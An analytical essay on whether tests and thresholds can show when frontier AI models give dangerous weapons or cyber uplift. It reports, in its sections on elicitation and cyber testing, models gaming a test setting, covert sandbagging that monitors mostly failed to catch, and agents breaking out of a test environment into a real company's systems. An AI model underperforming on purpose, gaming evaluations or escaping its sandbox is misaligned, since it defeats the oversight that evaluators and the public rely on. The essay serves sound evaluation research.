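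In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates, explaining in its change log that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. The company also acknowledges in its record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. The case for a safety margin is strong, but nobody has a reliable way to measure one. OpenAI's treatment of Astra is a workable substitute, since the company took precautions as soon as it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. This approach depends more on the quality of the tests, because a weak test can easily appear to rule the danger out.

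### Testing what a model can do

Gupta and Reddie would replace the companies' wording with benchmarks run by an independent body. They want these to test whether a model can do something dangerous, rather than only what it knows. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark tests mainly for hazardous knowledge, so a model can answer its questions about the ingredients of a nerve agent without being able to work out a viable way to make or deliver one.

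In their chemical test, evaluators would ask a model to design a new toxic molecule or a workable route for making one. They would score the result for predicted toxicity, novelty and feasibility, and would repeat the test with different tools and on ordinary hardware. To test cyber skills, they would give the model deliberately flawed software in a sealed environment and record how quickly it found the flaws and how often its attacks worked. A military test might measure how well a system recognises targets when its sensors are damaged or an enemy is jamming it. This test covers weapons integration, which the companies' thresholds largely leave out.

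Evaluators would keep rerunning these "live" tests as technology improved. Chip makers would have to provide new hardware for testing before they could get an export licence, and companies with large proprietary datasets would have to provide samples. Academics and other trusted researchers would use these resources to build the best systems they could. If they automated the discovery of software flaws on a cluster of mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to change its export limits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's standards agency, would be responsible for the testing. The National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers access to computing, would host the models in an enclave cut off from other networks.

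This is the most complete proposal because it lets the limits change with the evidence. It would also help with observability, since an agency would do the testing and companies would no longer be the only ones to know the results. But the scheme would encourage skilled people to find the cheapest way to build dangerous systems, and a leaked result could be more useful to an attacker than any output from a commercial model. Gupta and Reddie want to make public how the benchmarks are built and the overall results, with narrow redactions for security, but for some chemical tests it may be hard to publish enough to be useful without publishing too much.

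They also acknowledge that developers could train their models to do well or badly on the tests, that a central testing body could favour companies with privileged access to it, and that officials might neglect harms to civilians. They don't say what score should count as weaponised, so an agency would have to choose one.

### How vague are the thresholds?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation. If a company promises to act when a model gives "significant" help, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the company broke its promise.

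The reviewers scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria in late 2025. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices from across the industry would have scored 54 percent. The scores measure written policies, which may differ from what companies do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

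Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. The reviewers expected each company to state the probability and severity of harm it would tolerate, then translate these limits into a measurable sign of danger and a matching measurable standard of protection. For example, a company might commit to a particular level of security if novices using its model exceeded a particular success rate. Instead, the reviewers found that companies used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without stating any conditions, and phrases like "may consider" for important decisions such as pausing development.

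Anthropic defends some of this flexibility. It dropped its prespecified tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and because its best tests kept changing. It still says it can't describe in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It is reasonable not to fix a test years ahead, but even an honest company can decide what "significantly" means after seeing the results if it sets no cut-off before each round of testing.

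### One threshold, word by word

The wording of Anthropic's lower threshold leaves a lot open to interpretation. It refers to people with a basic technical background, "e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), which includes both a microbiologist who has grown bacteria and a programmer who has never entered a laboratory. A model might get the microbiologist through a procedure that the programmer would still fail, so if evaluators recruit programmers, the model has to be much better before it crosses the threshold. The threshold also covers groups, and ten graduates with different skills are more capable than any one of them. OpenAI's threshold requires a "relevant" background, which removes some of this uncertainty.

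Whether a model "helps" depends on what the person could have used instead, and Anthropic names no baseline here. Suppose one novice in a thousand could complete a dangerous procedure with the tools of 2021, and each of five successive models raises the success rate by one percentage point. With the fifth model the rate is 5.1 percent, about fifty times the original, but only one point higher than with the fourth. A company that compared each model with the previous one might never find that any model helped significantly. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed 2021 baseline. Anthropic's 2023 baseline for new weapons is also fixed, but it includes whatever help that year's chatbots could give.

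A threshold meant to warn of danger should keep a fixed baseline, even if officials later decide that a particular safeguard has become pointless. The case for a moving baseline is that restricting a new model protects few people if anyone can already download an equally capable open-weight one. That affects whether the restriction is still worthwhile, but the danger is just as great.

"Significantly" could refer to a ratio or to an absolute increase. A model that raises a novice's chance of success from one in a thousand to one in a hundred makes success ten times as likely, yet 99 novices in a hundred still fail. The expected number of successes rises from 0.01 to 0.1 if ten people try, and from one to ten if a thousand try. Whether the help is significant therefore depends partly on how many people want to carry out such an attack, which tests of the model cannot measure. A model can also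 help by saving an attacker time or money, or by preventing mistakes that would alert the police.

Anthropic's threshold requires help with both obtaining and deploying a weapon, whereas OpenAI's covers help with creating one. A model that could guide someone through producing a toxin but not through spreading it might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

Anthropic adds that the weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and elsewhere uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A chemical attack on a railway station could kill hundreds of people and still fall far short of that, so on a strict reading, mentioning chemical weapons would add almost nothing to the threshold. Karnofsky's damage figures, in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, are more specific.

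### A single number for capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a numerical measure for thresholds that all developers would share. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends *perplexity*, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, then

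Perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A perplexity of four means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Companies would have to agree on a secret test text, because a model trained on it would score too well. They would also have to allow for differences in how their models divide text into tokens, because these differences change the result.

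Of the proposed measures, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a shared text, seems most like an enrichment percentage. Unlike training compute, it reflects improvements in algorithms, and OpenAI calls it the closest approximation to a model's IQ. But it measures general ability, and a company's most capable model may also have the strongest safeguards. A small model trained only on virology papers could predict the shared text poorly and still be more useful to someone designing a pathogen than a model with a better score.

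## Can tests show that a capability threshold has been crossed?

Perplexity measures general ability, but the companies' thresholds concern particular skills, such as coaching a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into well-defended computers. Evaluators test these skills by asking a model questions, grading its work on longer tasks, running trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't, and letting the model attack software. The evidence generally gets stronger and more expensive in that order. A cyber test can come very close to the real danger, since an attack that works on a current browser in a laboratory would probably also work outside it, but nobody can ethically run the equivalent test for a biological weapon.

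### Questions about dangerous knowledge

Multiple-choice questions, such as those in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), are the cheapest test. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether many kinds of safety benchmark measure anything other than general ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge into one *capabilities score*. They chose the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the models.

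Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, then measured how well the rankings agreed. Identical rankings would give a correlation of 100 percent. The maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 percent, and the correlation between ordinary AI benchmarks averaged 67.5 percent. Weapons knowledge tracked general ability almost exactly. Because the researchers scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer, the more capable models came out as less safe.

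A threshold on hazardous knowledge would therefore have picked out much the same models as a threshold on school mathematics. The knowledge may still be dangerous, but a threshold meant specifically for weapons would in practice have been a threshold for general capability. Using the mathematics test would also have avoided the need to write weapons questions, which are themselves sensitive.

This pattern holds for models that developers trained in broadly similar ways, and most of those in the 2024 sample are now obsolete. A developer could weaken it by removing virology papers from the training data or by adding many more. Recent results also suggest that a model's biology scores do not always rise with its general ability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, found that Astra scored 65.9 percent on a test about human pathogens,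 against 66.5 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On another biology benchmark, Astra scored 61.6 percent against Sol's 67.6. Yet Astra was much better at cyberattacks. The biology tests may have little room left for improvement, and SecureBio left out questions that the models refused to answer, which makes the comparison less exact. But if the difference is real, separate thresholds for biology and cyber security are worth having.

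### Comparing models with experts

A model's score is easier to interpret if evaluators know how well people do on the same test. OpenAI compares its models with scientists on four sets of questions about laboratory work, because it thinks practical know-how is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a known biological threat. The table gives the scores as percentages. The last column counts every refusal as correct, since a model that refuses might have been able to answer correctly.

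| Test | Expert score used as the cut-off | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Errors in published procedures, 108 questions | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Unwritten know-how, 60 questions | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Errors in unpublished procedures, 156 questions | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

Astra passed three of the four cut-offs, and OpenAI decided to "precautionarily" treat the model as High in biology and chemistry. The test of unwritten know-how counts as a pass only because of the refusals. The cut-offs also rest on fairly few people. For unpublished procedures, OpenAI set the cut-off at the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, so two or three good or bad performances could have moved it noticeably.

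OpenAI may retire two of the tests that Astra passed because they could be *saturated*, meaning that the best models score too highly for the tests to distinguish between them. Saturation is common. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that companies could once use biology benchmarks to rule out danger because models did worse than experts. By early 2025, one OpenAI model outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A low score on such a test was good evidence that a model could not help much, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it can.

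For the Critical level, which covers helping an expert create a new threat, OpenAI has introduced harder tests. Models must predict the results of unpublished laboratory experiments, which they can't have seen in training. Astra scored below the cut-off on all four tests that OpenAI now uses. OpenAI set the cut-offs for the three newest tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says that choosing them was difficult. The tasks are also deliberately several steps removed from weapons. For example, one concerns viruses that infect only bacteria. Scoring below the cut-offs makes it less likely that Astra could help design a pathogen, but nobody has established how a model with that ability would score.

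Longer, *agentic* tests, which let a model use software and work through many steps, give a better idea of what it can do unaided. *ABC-Bench* (2026) sets tasks that combine biology with programming, and leading models already match or exceed experts on them. It also reports that a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled pieces of DNA. If such robots become common, a novice's lack of manual skill will be less of an obstacle, and evaluators will learn less from watching novices handle equipment.

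### Do novices do better with AI?

An *uplift trial* gives one group an AI system and another group ordinary resources, then compares how well they do. Two studies of models from about mid-2025 gave quite different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as philosophy and English, and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked under only one condition. Everyone worked on computers, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. People without AI could use ordinary internet searches. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores,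 novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in a real laboratory, where 153 people, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly gave about half of them the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests. The rest had the internet, with AI tools blocked. Participants had to work out for themselves, without being taught the techniques, how to do a series of tasks that resembles making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

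Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With only nine successes, the trial can't show whether AI helped. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 500 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

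There were some signs that AI helped. In growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

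The gap between four times on a computer and perhaps 1.4 times at a laboratory bench probably has several causes. Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. The models often recommended incorrect genetic sequences or materials, and novices may not notice such errors. Many participants also used AI badly. For example, two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in their study, where the models working alone often outperformed the novices using them.

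The laboratory trial is better evidence about what a novice could have done in 2025, but it is less informative about the worst case. A determined attacker might practise for longer than eight weeks or have better tools. But participants could choose materials from a stocked laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to buy them without attracting attention. Participants also never had to combine the tasks into one project. As of November 2026, the leading models are several generations ahead of those in the trial.

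Even a clear test result would not translate directly into a level of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to roughly double if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. Presumably they thought that a lack of laboratory skill is only one of the things that stop people from starting epidemics.

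### Deciding in advance what counts

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to define words like "significant" more precisely before starting the largest of the recent trials. Their Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, is unconnected with Gupta and Reddie's. In it, 527 people with limited scientific training wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used a new model from the start. Another used only internet searches. A third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts graded each plan four to six times without knowing whether AI had contributed.

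The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, was at least a tenth of the length of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans that people wrote from scratch with the model and in plans that they revised with it. Only the radiological plans met these conditions. Yet the experts rated between 19 and 69 percent of the model's instruction as expert-level, depending on the field, so a test of the quality of its answers would have indicated danger in all four. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and a repeat of the test no longer found material uplift.

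This improves on thresholds that depend on an evaluator's sense of what is significant. Its main limitation is that nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would work. A smaller trial is also less likely to find a statistically significant difference, so a company could stay below the threshold by recruiting fewer people. A cautious developer would instead check whether its trial was large enough to rule out a dangerous improvement.

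Small trials influence releases. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared how well the company's new model, Beam, and Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The participants had no access to a laboratory, and the company says the study is not statistically significant, but it was still one input to Reflection's assessment of the risk of releasing Beam. Because the baseline was another powerful model, the trial could show only whether Beam was more dangerous than what people already had.

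Large trials are rare mainly because they take so long. METR puts the cost of the 153-person trial at $1.9 million, less than its figure for one well-known set of biology questions. But a team of four worked on the trial for more than a year, and companies launched four leading models while it was running. Companies usually leave days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year and using the results to check cheaper tests. A company could then tighten its safeguards after release if a trial's results were worrying. Tightening safeguards later wouldn't work for open-weight models, which a developer can't recall.

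### Cyberattacks in a sealed environment

Cyber evaluators can check success automatically, because an attack either gains control of the target or it doesn't. ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks in the Astra evaluation, contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a description of each flaw and the later repair, and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for intermediate steps. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5 percent. Astra scored 100 percent, even when OpenAI allowed it the least time to reason.

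OpenAI questioned the perfect score. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different, published one and used that. Its training data may have included descriptions of many of these old flaws, a problem that evaluators call *contamination*. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. On that version Astra scored 39.0 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5 percent, according to noze's summary. The fall from 100 to 39 percent suggests that the old benchmark greatly overstated Astra's ability to exploit unfamiliar flaws, though Astra still did much better than the previous model. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

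Another cyber test uses a *cyber range*, a simulated network in which a model must get through several machines to reach a goal. This tests planning and persistence as well as the ability to exploit a single flaw. A range is still easier than an attack on a bank or a power company if nobody is defending the network and nothing happens when the attacker makes a mistake that would normally raise an alarm. Such a test may show that a model can carry out a long attack, but not whether it would escape notice.

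The strongest evidence about Astra came from experts who tested it on a real, well-defended browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI relied partly on these results when it confirmed the Critical rating in September. A working attack on current software demonstrates the dangerous skill without the need for a comparison with a group of novices.

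Deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold still required some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and success against one browser and one operating system does not prove that the model would succeed elsewhere. The results also do not show how well an ordinary customer could attack with the released product, since OpenAI measured the highest scores without the usual safeguards.

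A cyber test that goes wrong can also provide evidence. In 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cyber test called ExploitGym. This real intrusion was better evidence of ability than a test score would have been. It also showed that a sealed environment may not stay sealed. Anthropic, which has disclosed incidents of its own, has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty arising from such incidents.

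### Bringing out what a model can do

*Elicitation* is the work evaluators do to get the best performance from a model, such as trying different instructions, giving it better software or allowing it more time. Inadequate elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because further training, longer attempts or different tools might bring out more capability.

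Safety training makes it harder to elicit a model's full abilities. OpenAI attributes most of Astra's apparent jumps on some biology tests to a change in how often the model refused, rather than to new ability, because the adjusted score counts refusals as correct answers. For the Critical level, OpenAI also tests a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse, which gives a fairer picture of what an attacker might achieve by removing the safeguards. That version could still perform worse than a model an attacker had trained specifically for the task.

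Tests can overestimate ability too. Some early versions of Astra worked out how many correct answers a biology question had from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". OpenAI noticed this by reading transcripts, and it was one reason the company retired the test. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would probably have missed it.

The most troubling possibility is that a model underperforms deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on the WMDP questions, both lowered their accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 percent, a score that could pass for the honest result of a weaker model. When OpenAI also told the models to hide what they were doing, a monitor that reads their written reasoning caught nearly every case for GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11 percent for Astra. The first stage of OpenAI's normal monitoring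 caught almost none for either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not detect covert sandbagging reliably.

OpenAI had asked for this behaviour, so the experiment shows that Astra can hide its ability but not that it does so unprompted. But Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing poorly on safety tasks it dislikes, Transformer reported.

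His worry is not evidence that Astra's biology scores understate its ability, but low scores are harder to trust if a model can hide what it can do. Unlike a uranium sample, a capable model might recognise a test and deliberately score lower. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The more a model can work out this way, the less evaluators can learn from its written reasoning. The institute had too little time to complete its more realistic tests of whether monitoring Astra works.

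### Acting without a clear result

Anthropic faced this uncertainty in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It tested how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, and also used expert questioning, long virology tasks and tests of knowledge. The model's *System card* reports that these evaluations could not rule out the kind of help that ASL-3 protections are meant to address, so Anthropic released the model under those protections. Zhang and colleagues say that the trials with novices had shown notable uplift, but also that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. Anthropic had reason to worry but no firm evidence that the model would help someone make a working weapon.

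Anthropic was sensible to tighten its protections once its tests could no longer rule out a danger. If there was no danger, some biologists would get unhelpful refusals and the company would spend more on security. If the danger was real and the company waited for proof, that proof might be an attack. But the same reasoning then applies to every stronger model. The date on which a company first tightens its protections may therefore reflect when its tests stopped ruling out the danger rather than when the danger began.

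Anthropic now has this problem at its higher threshold, which concerns whether a model can replace a leading specialist. It already treats several models as having crossed the lower one. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, says the newest automated test for the higher threshold dates from May 2026, before that model's release. It urges the company to develop new tests with outsiders, run larger evaluations with people and commission independent assessments. Trials with experts will be harder than those with novices, because there are few specialists to recruit and no agreed way to grade a new design. METR still thinks researchers should start piloting them now.

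Since February 2026, Anthropic has also put less emphasis in its reporting on ruling a threshold in or out and more on an overall judgement of risk, according to *Section 2*, a published summary of part of its system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. This probably describes the evidence more honestly, but it makes the company harder to hold to account, because outsiders cannot point to a test result that should have triggered a response.

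### A danger found before the public knew

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that each had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption used online through tests of unreleased models. The flaws had always been there, but nobody had publicly reported them. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than intended.

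Testing before release had a clear benefit here, because it gave defenders some time that they would not have had if a customer or a foreign intelligence service had found the weaknesses first. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, which urged the operators of national security systems to speed up the same change. The companies also restricted access to the findings and began strengthening their models' safeguards.

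But the ability existed inside two companies before anyone outside could have known about it. Counting the chips in their data centres would not have revealed it, and neither would testing the models they had already released. A mathematical weakness in encryption also does not fit OpenAI's cyber thresholds well, and Anthropic has no cyber thresholds. A government that depended on those thresholds would have needed the companies to tell it about something the thresholds hardly cover.

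Both companies told the US government, but other governments and the public had to wait. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, citing Axios, reports that the companies and officials had to warn people without causing panic or helping attackers. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. This is reasonable while vulnerable systems remain in use, but it means that outsiders can't judge how much of the work the models did or how long the ability existed before the public warning.

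## Does the spread of access mark the danger?

OpenAI and Anthropic found the encryption flaws with unreleased models, so those models were no use to criminals. If either company had published the weights, anyone with enough chips could have tried to repeat the work. Many people who worry about AI helping to build weapons therefore care less about what the best model can do than about who can use a capable one and how much it costs them.

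The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that developers can build a model that helps with weapons without intending to, because medical research and security testing require many of the same skills. Anyone who then buys, steals or downloads the model gets those skills, and the price of using them keeps falling. The essay concludes that dangerous abilities will spread unless governments intervene.

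This reasoning suits weapons assistance, where the worry is how many people could do harm, but not decisive power, because a state is more likely to dominate its rivals with a model that nobody else has. As a model spreads, the danger from terrorists may grow while the danger from a single dominant state shrinks.

### Degrees of access

Access is narrowest when only a developer's own staff can use a model, as with Astra in early August 2026. A developer can then admit vetted users, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), calls Mythos Preview the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar.

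Any customer can use most commercial models, but the developer keeps the weights, screens requests and can close accounts. The developer loses that control if it publishes the weights or if someone steals them.

| Access | Who can use the model | Can the developer withdraw it? | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Yes | Only if the developer discloses it |
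| Vetted users | Selected customers, such as security teams | Yes | Usually, from the announcement |
| Public service | Any customer, subject to safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | No | They would see the release but not most of the use |
| Theft | The thief and anyone who gets a copy | No | Only if somebody detects it |

A rival can also acquire some of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models, which they could use to train their own. Offering a model to the public can therefore give competitors some of its ability, even if safeguards stop every terrorist from misusing it.

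Outsiders would struggle to measure how carefully a company checks its users or how well it protects its weights. If a company rejected half the applicants for vetted access, it might have strict standards or a lot of frivolous applicants. If it has never reported a theft, its security may be excellent, or it may have failed to notice a theft. Publishing the details of its security would also help thieves.

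### How far behind are open-weight models?

The delay before open-weight models match closed ones is much easier to measure. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) defines it as D − T, where D is an open-weight model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well on the same index. For example, the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index in June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The delay shows how long ago closed models reached GLM-5.2's score, but not how long Zhipu will take to gain the remaining nine points.

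Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has published several estimates of the delay. According to its *Open-weight models*, the delay averaged about three months in October 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the delay had averaged four months since January. Both figures are for general ability.

For cyber skills, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains the range. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model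 released almost seven months before it. AISI puts less weight on the simulated networks, because it had fewer of them and could not tell whether a model stalled for lack of cyber skill or lack of planning.

The latest estimate, from October 2026, concerns Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that it scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. That would put it level with models that preceded Mythos Preview, whereas Fasano and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are similarly good at building complete attacks. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a commercial interest in alarm about open weights. But American government testers also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and the disagreement amounts to a month or two.

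These figures don't show that the delay is growing. Epoch's general index and its cyber index measure different things, and the institute found that the delay was shrinking on its own cyber tests. The figures also count the delay only from a closed model's public release. If a company kept an ability to itself for several months before that, its own defenders had more time than the figures indicate.

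### The hardware

Someone who downloads a model still needs the hardware to run it. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, as is common, they fill 1,400 gigabytes. A good graphics card for home use holds about 32 gigabytes and an H100 holds 80, so a user would need at least 18 H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would move any cluster of more than 16 H100s into a monitored facility, which would make it hard to run Kimi K3 privately in this form.

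The hardware barrier is temporary, though. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. A dangerous ability could therefore reach well-equipped groups perhaps four to seven months after a company releases it in a closed model, and ordinary computers some months later. People who can't buy the hardware can also rent it.

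### What a task costs

The cost of a given ability is also falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent every three months, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

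At that rate, a task that costs C dollars today would cost C / 13ⁿ dollars after n years. A task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. An attacker with $10,000 could afford 10 attempts at it today, 130 next year and about 1,690 the year after.

A starting price of $1,000 is realistic for some attacks. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

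The calculation assumes that the cost of a harmful task falls at the same rate as the cost of reaching a benchmark score, although none of the five benchmarks tests cyberattacks or laboratory work. It also assumes a steady rate, but Roodman and Bye found that the cost falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach a score and only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The rate also varied by subject, from 7-fold a year for game puzzles to 19-fold for mathematics.

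Other researchers have found slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because models that reason at length use more tokens. The table applies each estimate to the same $1,000 task.

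| Assumption | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year, Roodman and Bye's average | $77 | $6 |
| 75-fold a year at first, slowing evenly to 4.7-fold | $27 | $3 |
| 7-fold a year, the slow end for game puzzles | $143 | $20 |
| 5-fold a year, the low end in *The Price of Progress* | $200 | $40 |
| Zhu's prices adjusted for quality | $482 | $232 |
| Zhu's price per completed task | $1,000 | $1,000 |

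Roodman and Bye's method fits this example best, because an attacker repeating a particular task can look for the cheapest model that can do it. Zhu's figure for completed tasks is closer to what a typical business spends, since businesses presumably keep moving to newer models that think for longer. Even so, a 13-fold fall probably overstates the savings for an attacker whose task needs many retries and a skilled person to check the results.

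Subsidies may also explain some of the decline in price. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. If that support ended, the price of their services might rise, but people who had already downloaded the weights would pay only for the chips and electricity to run them.

Prices are also difficult to compare between models from different developers. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. But V4-Pro could not reliably carry out a long attack, and it got less far in the simulated network than a weaker Claude model that was already seven months old.

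### Weapons that need materials and weapons that need expertise

Cheap expert advice matters more for some weapons than for others. *AI and Cheap Weapons* distinguishes weapons whose cost is mostly technical expertise from those whose cost is mostly materials and industry. Nuclear weapons depend heavily on materials, so even with a perfect technical adviser, a state would still need a large supply of uranium and a plant to enrich it.

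Chemical weapons are in between. The ingredients of the most effective nerve agents have no commercial use and governments monitor them, so an attacker who understands the chemistry may still be unable to buy them. AI could weaken this control by helping to design chemical agents whose ingredients regulators don't yet monitor.

Biological weapons depend more on expertise, because a well-funded group can set up a basic laboratory. The essay cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had plenty of money, but its attempts to use botulinum toxin and anthrax failed because its members did not understand the strains they were growing. Its sarin was also too impure to kill on a massive scale. The essay concludes that with better technical help its weapons would have been "many orders of magnitude more lethal".

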